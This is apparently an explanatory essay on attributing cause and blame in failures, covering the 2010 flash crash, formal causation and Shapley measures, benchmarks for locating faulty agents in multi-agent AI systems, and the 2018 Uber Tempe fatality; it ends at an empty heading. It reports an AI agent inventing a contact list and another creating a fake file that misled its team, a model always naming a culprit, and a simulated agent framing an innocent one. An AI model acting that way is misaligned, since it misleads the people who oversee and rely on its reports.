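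Money and power affect how hard people fight over the unsettled part of an explanation. After the 1987 crash, the regulators' own jurisdiction was at stake. Grundfest lists a House bill to move stock-index futures from the CFTC to the SEC, and another to move options from the SEC to the CFTC. In July 1988 the SEC sent Congress a proposal that would have given it authority over equity-related products. The case for that proposal was stronger if futures had caused the crash. The Brady task force had no jurisdiction to defend, but Wall Street firms including Goldman Sachs and Merrill Lynch had helped with its work for free.

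Interests alone can't explain why some accounts remain unresolved. Few people had much to gain or lose from a finding about October 2014, yet investigators still could not name a cause. An investigator's stake in a finding is also poor evidence that the finding is false. CME Group had a strong interest in defending its exchange in 2010, but its figures on the timing of the large sale were sound.

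### When each firm's safeguards work

Bo Hee Min and Christian Borch offer a reason why some market failures have no culprit. They start from normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems whose parts are tightly coupled and interact in ways that nobody planned or can readily understand. In a tightly coupled system, one part's output passes straight to the next, leaving people little time to step in. Perrow also thought that safety devices often make things worse, because they add complexity and encourage overconfidence.

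A rival school studies organisations, such as aircraft carrier crews, that run dangerous operations for years with few accidents. Its members credit this record to habits like reporting small failures and letting the person with the most expertise decide in an emergency, whatever their rank.

Min and Borch drew on 189 interviews across the trading industry and fieldwork at Tyler Capital, a London firm of about 50 people that trades futures with machine-learning models. They recommend the careful school's habits to trading firms, partly to prevent another failure like Knight's. But they argue that when many firms take the same precautions, those precautions can worsen a market-wide failure.

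Suppose ten firms each stand ready to buy 300 contracts, and investors want to sell 2,000. If one firm stops trading, the other nine can still buy everything. Now suppose all ten protect themselves with a rule to stop trading after a 3 percent fall, and the first 500 contracts sold push the price down that far. Every rule works as intended, so all ten firms stop and nobody is left to buy the other 1,500.

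The automatic pauses at share-trading firms on 6 May fit this argument. Each firm paused separately, which removed buyers while others kept selling, so prices moved further. The five-second halt in Chicago appears to have helped, perhaps because it stopped everyone at once and then brought buyers and sellers back together.

Some of the argument is less well supported. Min and Borch give the New York exchange's data delays a larger role than the CFTC and SEC staffs did. Tyler Capital is an unusual firm that let the researchers name it and hoped to set a standard for the industry, though it did share details of its own incidents. Perrow's theory is also hard to apply consistently. Some scholars called the 2008 financial crisis a normal accident, but Perrow blamed wrongdoing by financiers. The theory can explain why markets like these will crash from time to time, but it does little to explain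 why one crashed on 6 May rather than on another tense afternoon.

If the argument is right, it also helps explain why such accounts stay disputed. When every firm followed sensible rules, prosecutors have nobody to charge and newspapers have nobody to blame. Rules aimed at single firms would also miss the problem. Since 2018, European law has required trading firms to test their algorithms and keep effective risk controls, but Min and Borch think a firm could formally comply without making the market much more stable.

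### Remedies that did not wait for agreement

The SEC (2010) approved the first new safeguard on 10 June, five weeks after the crash and almost four months before the final report. If a share in the S&P 500 index moved 10 percent within five minutes, every US exchange had to pause trading in it for five minutes. The exchanges were to start as early as the next day. On 10 September, the SEC extended the scheme to about 1,000 large companies and some exchange-traded funds, and clarified when exchanges could cancel trades.

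These circuit breakers did not require agreement on what had triggered the crash, but they did depend on the view that single shares had been disrupted because some venues slowed trading while others carried on. They had less to do with the broad fall. Most securities had stayed within 10 percent of their 2:40 prices, so the new rule would probably not have paused them.

Exchanges also introduced market-wide trading halts in 1988, as the Brady task force had recommended, although there was still no agreement on what had caused the 1987 crash. The market-wide halts in force on 6 May 2010 did not take effect because the market did not fall far enough that day.

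The SEC then approved a ban on placeholder quotes on 8 November, and the rules took effect on 6 December. The exchanges' proposals had appeared in the Federal Register on 24 and 27 September, days before the final report, and the SEC received no comments on them. For most of the day, market makers in the largest shares had to post bids within 8 percent of the best bid. A posted bid could then drift another 1.5 percentage points away before they had to update it. If the best bid for a share is $40, a market maker can't post a new bid below $36.80, though before the ban it could bid one cent. The limit was 30 percent for shares outside the circuit-breaker scheme. The band moves with the market, so it can't stop a share from falling, but it makes a sudden drop to one cent much less likely.

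The silence over this proposal fits the pattern in the disputes. It was clear how the one-cent trades happened, and hardly anyone wanted to defend a price at which nobody intended to trade. When the SEC announced the ban, it also listed its new rule on brokers' risk controls, which it later used against Knight.

Regulators then replaced the single-share pauses with a system called limit up-limit down, which prevents trades too far from a share's recent average price. Retirement Income Journal's *The SEC approves new circuit breakers to control market volatility* gives the limits as 5 percent either way for the most heavily traded shares and 10 percent for others. If one of the most heavily traded shares has averaged $40 over the past five minutes, nobody can trade it below $38 or above $42.

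That system paused trading almost 1,300 times on 24 August 2015, mostly in exchange-traded funds. Firms found it hard to price a fund while trading in some of the shares it held had stopped, which fits Perrow's view of safety devices.

Acting early can also bias the investigation. By the time the final report came out, the SEC had publicly committed to several remedies, which gave it some reason to prefer an explanation that justified them. There is no sign that this changed the report's findings. Waiting for the explanation to be settled would have been hard to justify, because parts of it are still disputed 16 years later.

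### The audit trail

The most ambitious remedy was the consolidated audit trail, which the SEC proposed twenty days after the crash. Investigators had struggled to piece together the record of share orders, and this single database would follow each order from when a broker received it until it was filled or cancelled.

The Consolidated Audit Trail took 14 years to build. The SEC adopted the rule in July 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan in November 2016 (*Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)*, 2017). The exchanges reported in July 2024 that the system was fully in place. It would have answered two of the hardest factual questions for the investigators of 2010: when the order books for shares thinned out, and what one trader was doing across several brokers.

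The Consolidated Audit Trail has cost far more to operate than planned. In its *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the SEC compares its 2016 estimate of about $56 million a year with an initial 2025 budget of over $248 million and a 2026 budget of about $156 million. The designers expected roughly 15 trillion records a year, but the system received 154 trillion in 2024. In 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's order on how to divide the costs.

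The other objection to the database was privacy. In November 2026, the head of the American Securities Association, an industry group, said it had long been "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). By then the SEC had already dropped the requirement to collect names, addresses and other personal details. Investigators can still use a code to follow one customer's orders, but they must ask brokers separately who the customer is.

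On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to scrap the 2012 rule and run the audit trail itself with money from Congress. Exchanges and brokers would send substantially the same data directly to the agency. According to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), the exchange companies Nasdaq and Cboe and the trading firm Citadel had supported public funding, and anyone may comment on the proposal until 25 January 2027.

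The proposal would let most firms' clocks differ from official time by up to 50 milliseconds, so two compliant clocks could be 100 milliseconds apart. A price change in Chicago can move share prices in New Jersey within a few milliseconds. When firms react to each other that quickly, their timestamps might not show who acted first.

The audit trail covers shares and options but not futures, although the Brady task force asked in 1988 for information systems that would monitor related markets together. If the crash of 6 May happened again, the audit trail would contain the orders for Accenture shares, but investigators would still have to get records of the sale of 75,000 E-mini futures from the CFTC and the Chicago exchange.

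## Dividing responsibility among interacting systems

Even with a record of every order, investigators would need a rule for dividing responsibility for a crash among the traders who contributed to it. Lawyers, computer scientists and economists have all proposed rules, but these can lead to different results even for a crash with only three sellers.

### When removing one seller changes nothing

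Suppose a market crashes if automated programs sell at least 100 contracts within a minute. Program A sells 60, B sells 50 and C sells 40, for a total of 150, so the market crashes.

Under the but-for test, a program is a cause of the crash if the market would not have crashed without it. Without A, the others would have sold 90 and the market would not have crashed. Without B, sales would have been exactly 100, and without C they would have been 110, so the market would have crashed in either case, and A is the only but-for cause.

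A's 60 contracts could not have crashed the market without B or C, although the but-for test seems to clear them both. The crash was overdetermined, because A and B were enough to cause it, and so were A and C. The problem is starker if two programs each sell 100 contracts. Removing either one still leaves a crash, so neither counts as a cause under the test. The crash of 6 May 2010 may have been overdetermined too.

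Tort law, which deals with compensation for harm, has a test for such cases called NESS, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A factor passes if it belongs to a set of factors that was enough to produce the outcome but would not have been enough without that factor. A and B together sold 110, and neither reached 100 alone, so both pass. C passes because of its combination with A. All three programs therefore count as causes under the NESS test, but the test doesn't rank them.

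### Actual causes and degrees of responsibility

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl defined actual causation, meaning what caused one particular event. Halpern revised their definition in 2015, and *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) uses the revised version to audit groups of AI agents. Under this version, a set of factors is an actual cause if it meets two conditions. Changing those factors, while holding chosen other facts as they really were, would have prevented the outcome, and changing only some of them would not have been enough.

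B and C pass this test as a pair. Removing both would have reduced sales to 60 and prevented the crash, but removing only one would not have prevented it. Each is therefore part of an actual cause, while A is an actual cause by itself.

Holding other facts fixed matters when one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. Suppose program D sells to every waiting bid and crashes the price, and E's identical order arrives a moment later to find no bids left. Without D, E would have caused the same crash, so D is not a but-for cause. But E's order traded nothing. If one holds that fact fixed and removes D, the bids remain and the price does not crash. D is therefore an actual cause and E is not, which is what most people would say.

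In 2004 Hana Chockler and Halpern added a way to measure how responsible each factor is. A factor's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make it a but-for cause. A is already a but-for cause, so k is 0 and its degree is 1. B becomes one if C is absent, because A and B together sell 110 and A alone sells only 60. That is one change, so B's degree is 1/2. C's degree is also 1/2, because if B is absent, A and C together sell exactly 100.

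The three degrees measure how close each program came to being decisive. They add up to 2 rather than 1, so they are unsuitable for dividing costs.

### Shapley shares

The Shapley value does produce shares that add up to one. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing the gains of a group whose members contribute different amounts. To apply it to the crash, imagine that the programs enter the market one at a time, and give the whole crash to the program that takes total sales to 100. A program's share is its average over every possible order of entry:

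share of program i = (orders in which i takes the total to the threshold) / n!

Here n is the number of programs, and n! is the number of possible orders. Three programs have six.

| Order of entry | Running total | Program that takes it to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60, 110, 150 | B |
| A, C, B | 60, 100, 150 | C |
| B, A, C | 50, 110, 150 | A |
| B, C, A | 50, 90, 150 | A |
| C, A, B | 40, 100, 150 | A |
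| C, B, A | 40, 90, 150 | A |

A's share is 4/6, or 2/3, and B and C get 1/6 each. The orderings are imaginary, since the programs may all have sold at once, but they treat the programs evenly. B and C get the same share because each makes the same difference to any group it joins. A sold 40 percent of the contracts, so its 2/3 share is not a measure of how much it sold.

### How the description changes the answer

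Now suppose the market can absorb more and crashes only when sales reach 120. All three programs are needed to reach that total, so each is a but-for cause, with a degree of 1 and a Shapley share of 1/3. A's share has halved, although it sold the same 60 contracts. A program's share therefore depends on how much the market can absorb, which its owner may know nothing about.

The shares also depend on how one describes the outcome. If each contract sold adds a little damage and there is no threshold, the natural shares are 40, 33 and 27 percent.

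"Without A" has so far meant that A sells nothing. If A's owner would otherwise have used a gentler program that sold 30 contracts, total sales would have been 120, and a market that crashes at 100 would still have crashed. A critic can say that A's sale was necessary for the crash, and the owner can reply that the gentler program would not have prevented it. Both are right, because the critic is comparing A's sale with no sale and the owner is comparing it with the gentler program.

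All these calculations treat 60, 50 and 40 as fixed amounts, but trading programs respond to one another. Suppose B sells only if A does. If the market crashes once sales reach 100 contracts, every measure stays the same, because B and C could never have reached 100 without A. However, A's decision now determines whether 110 of the 150 contracts are sold, which the measures don't reflect. Without A, sales would fall to 40 instead of 90.

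If the market crashes at 80, B's rule also changes each program's share of responsibility. If B sells independently, any two programs are enough to cause the crash, so none is a but-for cause. If B sells only in response to A, the market does not crash without A, so A is a but-for cause.

| Situation | But-for causes | Degrees for A, B, C | Shapley shares for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash at 100 | A | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
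| Crash at 120 | A, B and C | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Crash at 80 | None | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Crash at 100, B sells only if A does | A | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| Crash at 80, B sells only if A does | A | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |

In the last row, A's share has doubled because of a rule in B's program. The record of sales would look the same with or without that rule, so an investigator working only from the record could not tell which shares were right.

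Some people would hold B's owner responsible for B's 50 contracts, even though B would not have sold without A. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, defends his Downstream Principle, under which an agent that receives a signal is responsible for how it reacts because it could have done otherwise. The principle is less convincing when A's owner sets out to provoke the response, as Navinder Sarao did with sell orders he meant to cancel.

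B's owner could also exploit the rule. Du and Chen simulated an agent that issued a harmful command only when an innocent agent had sent it a message. Two attacks of this general kind gave the innocent agent a degree of responsibility of 1 in all 600 simulated incidents. Assigning blame by causal share alone would therefore punish the innocent agent.

The question of how much each system caused has an exact answer once someone specifies the outcome, the alternative to compare it with, how the systems respond to one another, and the rule for dividing the shares. People who disagree about a system's share may do so only because they specified these things differently.

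### Which agent and which step

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task and carries it out in steps, often with tools such as a web browser. Developers increasingly build teams of agents that pass work to one another. When a team gives a wrong answer, its developers want to know which agent made the mistake, and when.

Who&When, a benchmark published in 2025, tests methods for identifying which agent caused a failure and at which step. It contains logs of 184 failed runs, 58 by a team of agents that people designed and 126 by teams that an algorithm assembled. For each log, experts named the decisive step, defined as the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. Methods score points for naming the same agent and step as the experts.

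This is the but-for test with a tie-break. If the market crashes at 120, A, B and C are equally but-for causes, and whichever sold first would get the label. If two errors were each enough to ruin a run, correcting one would usually leave the other in place, so strictly speaking there would be no decisive step.

The best method in the first tests identified the agent responsible for a failure 53.5 percent of the time, but the step responsible only 14.2 percent of the time. Scores have since risen considerably. *AgenTracer* trained a small model on failures that its developers created by replaying and sabotaging other runs. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traced how each error spread through the log, then asked a language model whether fixing a suspect step would have prevented the failure. *BLADE* (Guo,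 Long and Zhang, 2026) checked whether each agent had correctly used the information it received.

| Method | Agent, designed team | Step, designed team | Agent, assembled teams | Step, assembled teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4o reading the whole log | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| *AgenTracer* | 63.8% | 20.7% | 63.7% | 37.3% |
| Liao and colleagues | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
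| Guo and colleagues | 58.6% | 31.0% | 66.7% | 54.0% |

On the designed team, the last two methods differ by about one log out of 58 in how often they find the step. Much of the progress may also come from the model that reads the log. When Guo and colleagues simply gave their model, Jev, the whole log and asked for the decisive step, it was right 50 percent of the time on the assembled teams, against 15.9 percent for GPT-4o. But Liao and colleagues' method did worse with three newer open-weight models than with GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

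The labels may also be limiting the scores. Nobody re-ran the 184 failures to check that fixing the labelled step would have helped. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which three hired experts marked faulty steps in 289 similar logs, without any hints about what a good run should look like. The experts disagreed in up to about 60 percent of cases. In one example, an analyst blamed an early step because he or she expected the agents to start by searching the web, while another thought that starting with code was acceptable and blamed a later step. Like the critic and the owner of program A, they had read the same log with different alternatives in mind. A method that matches a single official label half the time may therefore be closer to expert performance than its score suggests.

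A larger benchmark, *Who&When Pro*, gets firmer labels by creating the failures itself. Each of its 12,326 failed runs replays the start of a successful run exactly, then continues from an inserted error. *ReCast* (2026), a later study that used the data, reports that the benchmark kept only errors that turned success into failure. Each inserted error is therefore a but-for cause by construction. On three sets of these runs, Guo and colleagues found the right step between 56.6 and 80.9 percent of the time.

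The higher scores could mean that the labels are better or that inserted errors are easier to spot. Some evidence supports the second explanation. Decisions that Guo and colleagues flagged as a misuse of information were the decisive step in 59.5 percent of cases on one set of inserted errors, but in only 11.9 percent on the natural failures of Who&When. The selection also leaves out overdetermined failures, because errors were inserted only into successful runs, which excludes any run that would have failed anyway.

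### Audita and CulpaBench

Du and Chen built their audit system, Audita, partly for cases that a single label cannot describe. Each agent signs its messages, cites the earlier messages it is acting on and states their intended effect. Audita stores these messages in a record that nobody can alter unnoticed. After a failure, it works backwards from the outcome and discards commands that never took effect, like program E's order. It then applies Halpern's definition to the rest and calculates each agent's degree of responsibility.

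Audita reports a cause only after re-running the incident without it and finding that the outcome becomes less likely. It also compares each agent's conduct with duties registered beforehand. It can therefore find that an agent caused harm without breaching a duty, or breached a duty without affecting the outcome.

The main measure is responsibility error, which adds up the differences between each agent's reported degree of responsibility and its true one. Suppose two commands were each enough to cause an accident, so that each has a true degree of 1/2. Removing either command alone would not have prevented the accident, so a method that removes one command at a time gives both a degree of 0, and its error is 1.

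One test used a team of language models to solve school maths problems. The team had a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that combined the solvers' answers, and a verifier. The other test was CulpaBench, a set of more than 1,000 incidents in a simulated robot facility. The incidents are modelled on 42 public records of real robot accidents. Some have two causes, each sufficient on its own, and in others an agent failed to order a halt.

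| Method | Error on maths team | Average error on five CulpaBench accident types |
|---|---|---|
| Language model reading the whole log | 0.589 | 0.303 |
| Removing one step at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 | 0.367 |
| Audita | 0.170 | 0.000 |

A version of Audita without access to the correct maths answers did slightly better still, at 0.159. In 138 of the 145 maths failures, the correct attribution included both a solver that made a mistake and the aggregator that should have kept the mistake out of the final result. A benchmark that allows only one responsible component would have left out one of them in those cases.

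Audita's zero error on CulpaBench shows only that it calculates correctly under its own definitions of degree and duty, because the benchmark's true answers follow the same definitions. A method that uses another definition gets a high error even when it makes no mistake. In the first A, B and C example, the degrees are 1, 1/2 and 1/2, and the Shapley shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Both are correct under their own definitions, but the Shapley shares have an error of 1 when measured against the degrees.

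The scores also mix attribution with blame. Removing the duties raises Audita's error on the maths team from 0.170 to 0.408, because the true answers depend on duties. When Du and Chen changed the standard of duty but not the causal facts, the finding of fault flipped in 69.8 percent of cases.

One result doesn't depend on how responsibility is graded. In 300 simulated accidents that nobody had caused, Audita named no one, while the language model, Qwen2.5-72B, named a culprit every time, although the instructions offered "NONE" as an answer. Qwen2.5-72B is another 2024 model, so a current one might do better. The tendency matters because companies may be tempted to ask a model what went wrong and accept the name it gives.

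A cut-down version of Audita identified the right agent 40.8 percent of the time on the Who&When logs, which nobody can re-run. The same language model identified the right agent between 41 and 51 percent of the time when it only read the logs. Audita's advantage comes from its access to re-runs.

### What an exact re-run requires

Investigators can get a true answer to a but-for question if they can restore a system to an earlier moment and it then behaves exactly as it did the first time. They restore it again, change one thing and let it continue. Any difference in the outcome must come from the change. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that anyone who attributes an agent's failure to something in its history should support the claim with such a test or with a method that such tests have validated.

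Pakhomov and Nijkamp's own experiment shows how easily a re-run can go wrong. They used a fixed script in place of an AI model, in a test environment where tools sometimes failed at random, and saved the state of their runs at 24 points. They restored each saved state five times, and the five copies always agreed with one another. But the copies differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20 percent of the time. The saved files left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once they restored that position, every copy matched the original. The final scores were the same throughout, so checking only outcomes would have missed the problem.

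Investigators could restore the market of 6 May 2010 in this way only if they had the code, positions and internal state of every trading program, and if the people involved could forget what happened next.

Replaying the recorded orders without the suspect's does not show what would have happened if the suspect had not traded. In the case where B sells only if A does, an investigator who deletes A's 60 contracts from the record and adds up the rest gets 90, but the correct total is 40 because B would not have sold either. The record includes traders' responses to one another, so deleting one trader's orders leaves in place other traders' reactions to them. A simulated market can model how traders react to one another, and anyone can re-run it exactly, but its results apply to the real market only to the extent that its assumptions about real traders are accurate.

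Many AI agents fall between the test environment and the market in how exactly their runs can be repeated. A company that runs its own model on its own machines can often repeat a run exactly. Du and Chen did this by processing one request at a time, because handling several together changes how the computer rounds numbers and can change the model's output. When an agent uses a model over the internet, investigators usually can't control how requests are processed, so they have to compare many runs.

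Suppose an agent's task fails in 80 of 100 runs with the original version of a step and in 30 of 100 with a corrected version. The original step raises the risk of failure, but nobody can say for certain that correcting it would have prevented this particular failure. If the agent was negotiating with another company's agent, investigators may also be unable to restore that agent to its earlier state.

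### Who caused it and who authorised it

Finding the agent that caused a failure does not always identify a person or company that can answer for it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, separates causal attribution, which means finding which agent caused an outcome, from principal attribution, which means finding who authorised the agent's action.

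Suppose an agent deletes a customer database while using an account that six employees share. The logs may show exactly which command deleted it, so causal attribution succeeds, but principal attribution fails because the account doesn't identify which employee the agent was acting for. Principal attribution can also fail because an agent serves several people and nobody recorded who asked for what, or because the company never linked the agent to a responsible owner. Reid and colleagues think existing identity systems can close all three gaps.

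Causal attribution is harder, and they describe three ways it can fail. The record of the agents' actions may be incomplete. Investigators may have a complete record but be unable to identify the decisive step. Or there may be no decisive step, because the harm came from the interaction of many individually reasonable actions.

Reid and colleagues think that better records would solve the first two problems. That seems right for missing records but doubtful for identifying the decisive step. The three experts who disagreed so often had complete logs. They needed to agree on what the agents should have done, which no log contains.

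Reid and colleagues describe a case that shows the difficulty. In 2025 four AI agents were organising an event in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share a group chat and files. OpenAI's o3 referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. When o3 asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look it up, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and the other agents then treated the file as evidence that the list was real. They searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

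The invented list was a but-for cause of the wasted time. The empty file may have been one too, since a reply that no list existed could have ended the search on the first day. The Who&When rule would label o3's step because it came first. Someone who wants to prevent a repeat might care more about the file, because models will sometimes invent things and other agents need a way to check them.

### When the harm belongs to the group

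When no single step was decisive in causing a harm, Reid and colleagues conclude that one can only attribute the outcome to the participating agents together. Suppose 100 programs each sell 2 contracts, and the market crashes if total sales reach 100. Total sales are 200, so the market would still crash without any one program, since the others sell 198. Each program has a Shapley share of 1/100 and a degree of responsibility of 1/51, because 50 others would have to drop out before its 2 contracts mattered. These numbers are correct but of little use to anyone trying to prevent the next crash, and it is more informative to say that the 100 programs caused it together.

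The obvious objection is that this excuses everyone. Each owner can truthfully say that the market would still have crashed without their program. If the owners split a fine equally, each may pay less than they earned by selling and so have no reason to change. A careless owner can also avoid individual blame.

Investigators can look for but-for causes among the rules that the programs share. A limit of 90 contracts a minute on total sales would have prevented this crash, so the lack of such a limit was a but-for cause even though no single program was. Some responsibility may therefore lie with whoever could have set one. Investigators can also examine each owner's conduct, since attributing the harm to a group doesn't rule out finding that one member broke a rule.

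Reid and colleagues also recommend deciding in advance who will answer for a system, such as its owner or the person who approves its actions, so that accountability doesn't depend on identifying a decisive step after an incident. This is fair only if that person can stop the agents.

A shared limit is easiest to arrange when one organisation runs every agent, because that organisation can set the limit and be held responsible if it doesn't. If 100 companies run one program each, they need an exchange, platform or contract that binds them all. Agents that meet on the open internet have no central authority over them, so there may be nobody who could have set a limit.

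## Who gets blamed when AI is involved

Police, prosecutors and journalists seldom use a formal rule to divide responsibility for an accident. They name whoever they think was at fault, and people with the same evidence can name different culprits. This happened after a death in Tempe, Arizona, about which federal investigators published an unusually detailed record.

On the night of 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was testing was driving itself when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but she was looking down until about a second before the impact.

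The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, took 20 months to complete its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

### Why the car did not stop

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. At 44 miles an hour, the car needed just over two seconds of full braking to stop.

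| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software labels her a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The label switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software labels her a bicycle and predicts that she will stay out of the car's path |
| 1.5 | It labels her an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It recognises that a collision is imminent and begins a one-second delay before it may brake hard |
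| 0.2 | It sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the steering wheel |

The software predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it changed the object's label. Herzberg was walking steadily from left to right, yet the software kept treating her as a new object that was standing still or travelling along the next lane. It also made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

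Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car made no sound to alert her when it began. After the delay, the software could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision entirely. It was too late for that, so the car did not brake hard even to soften the impact.

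The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, in 20 versions that varied how Herzberg might have walked. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed its sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, also found that a standard model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

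### What the safety board found about the people involved

The operator spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards where she had put her phone. Her account with a video service was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, which was part of her job, just before the crash, but the tablet's records showed that she had not. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time.

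Uber had put two people in each test car until autumn 2017, when it switched to one to run more cars. A camera filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Even so, in less than a year Uber caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones. It dismissed nine and retrained nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked recordings of the operator in the Tempe crash, who had completed the same route 73 times. The division that ran the tests had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department and no formal safety plan.

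The NTSB attributed the operator's long distraction to automation complacency, which means paying too little attention to a machine because it rarely fails. People are very poor at monitoring such machines, and as a machine improves, it has fewer failures to keep its operator alert.

Arizona let companies test self-driving cars with a person on board without applying for approval or submitting a risk management plan. Federal safety guidance was voluntary. Herzberg had also broken state law by crossing where she did, and the level of methamphetamine in her blood strongly indicated impairment. There were signs against crossing there, but brick paving on the central strip looked like a path. The city replaced the paving with rocks after the crash.

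The NTSB determined that the "probable cause" was the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing factors, followed by Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight.

The but-for test does not explain why the NTSB's statement of cause lists the operator first. Herzberg would probably have survived if the operator had been paying attention, but also if Volvo's emergency braking had been active, or if the software had kept track of Herzberg's earlier positions. The statement does not mention the software's mistakes. The investigators reasoned that an experimental system will make mistakes, so they focused on whether Uber had protected the public from them.

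That is a sensible way to assess a test programme, but the same reasoning applies to the operator. If automation typically distracts operators, Uber should have expected that too. Applying the reasoning consistently would give more weight to the company's failure to prepare for either problem. Ranking the operator first makes more sense if the question is who could still have prevented the death in the final seconds.

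The NTSB does not assign fault, and federal law bars its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages. But a reader who sees only the phrase "probable cause" could easily take it for a finding of fault.

### What the prosecutors decided

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, where Tempe is, had a potential conflict of interest, so the case went to prosecutors in Yavapai County, according to WAMC's *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* (2019). On 4 March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Sullivan Polk, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that her office gave no further reasons.

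Insurance Journal (2019) reported that Polk recommended that the Tempe police investigate the operator further. The police had already called the crash "entirely avoidable". According to KNAU's *Arizona Prosecutor Says Uber Not Criminally Liable in Crash* (2019), Polk also returned the case to the Phoenix area for a decision on charges.

A company may have contributed to a death even if prosecutors decide not to charge it. They must prove every element of a crime, and careless management may not meet the definition of any. Without Polk's reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether she doubted that Uber had contributed, that anyone there had the state of mind a crime requires, or that she could prove either. She also made her decision eight months before the NTSB published its final findings about the company.

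In 2020 a grand jury charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to endangerment, a lesser offence, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Endangerment in Arizona means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury, so a conviction does not require proof that the defendant caused a death. As with Navinder Sarao after the 2010 market crash, one person was convicted and no trial tested the competing explanations of the cause.

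### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, a human operator who had only limited control over what happened can receive most of the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. She calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

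One of her examples is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Operators at the nuclear plant shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and early news reports blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the level of cooling water in the steam generator tank, and managers had put off dealing with a filter that kept clogging. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked its airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots reacted wrongly. American news coverage concentrated on the pilots, though French investigators also cited the pilots' training and how the aircraft's systems presented information to them.

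Elish also describes a case in which no moral crumple zone formed. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Its technicians could not see that it had malfunctioned, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiries in which investigators found the manufacturer at fault. She therefore expects operators to take the blame mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents, when people look for a culprit before investigators have reported.

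The Tempe crash fits that description. Television stations and websites repeatedly showed footage of the operator looking down, and within days the police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault. Elish, writing before any charges were filed, treated the case as a likely example.

The evidence that the operator had limited control is weaker. Elish relied on the NTSB's preliminary report, when it still seemed possible that the operator had been looking at the car's tablet. The final report ruled this out. The operator had a clear view of the road, could have stopped the car, and was breaking a rule she had learned in training. Blaming her is not the mistake that blaming a Therac-25 technician would have been.

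However, Uber gave her a task that people do badly, removed the colleague who might have noticed her phone, and seldom checked on her. Its managers had less control than she did over the final seconds, but far more over how likely an operator was to be distracted when the software failed. Although the operator was at fault, Elish's concept fits the criminal outcome because no one who made those decisions was charged. It fits the wider response less well, because Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash and the company closed its Tempe operation that May.

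### How people judge humans and AI systems in a chain

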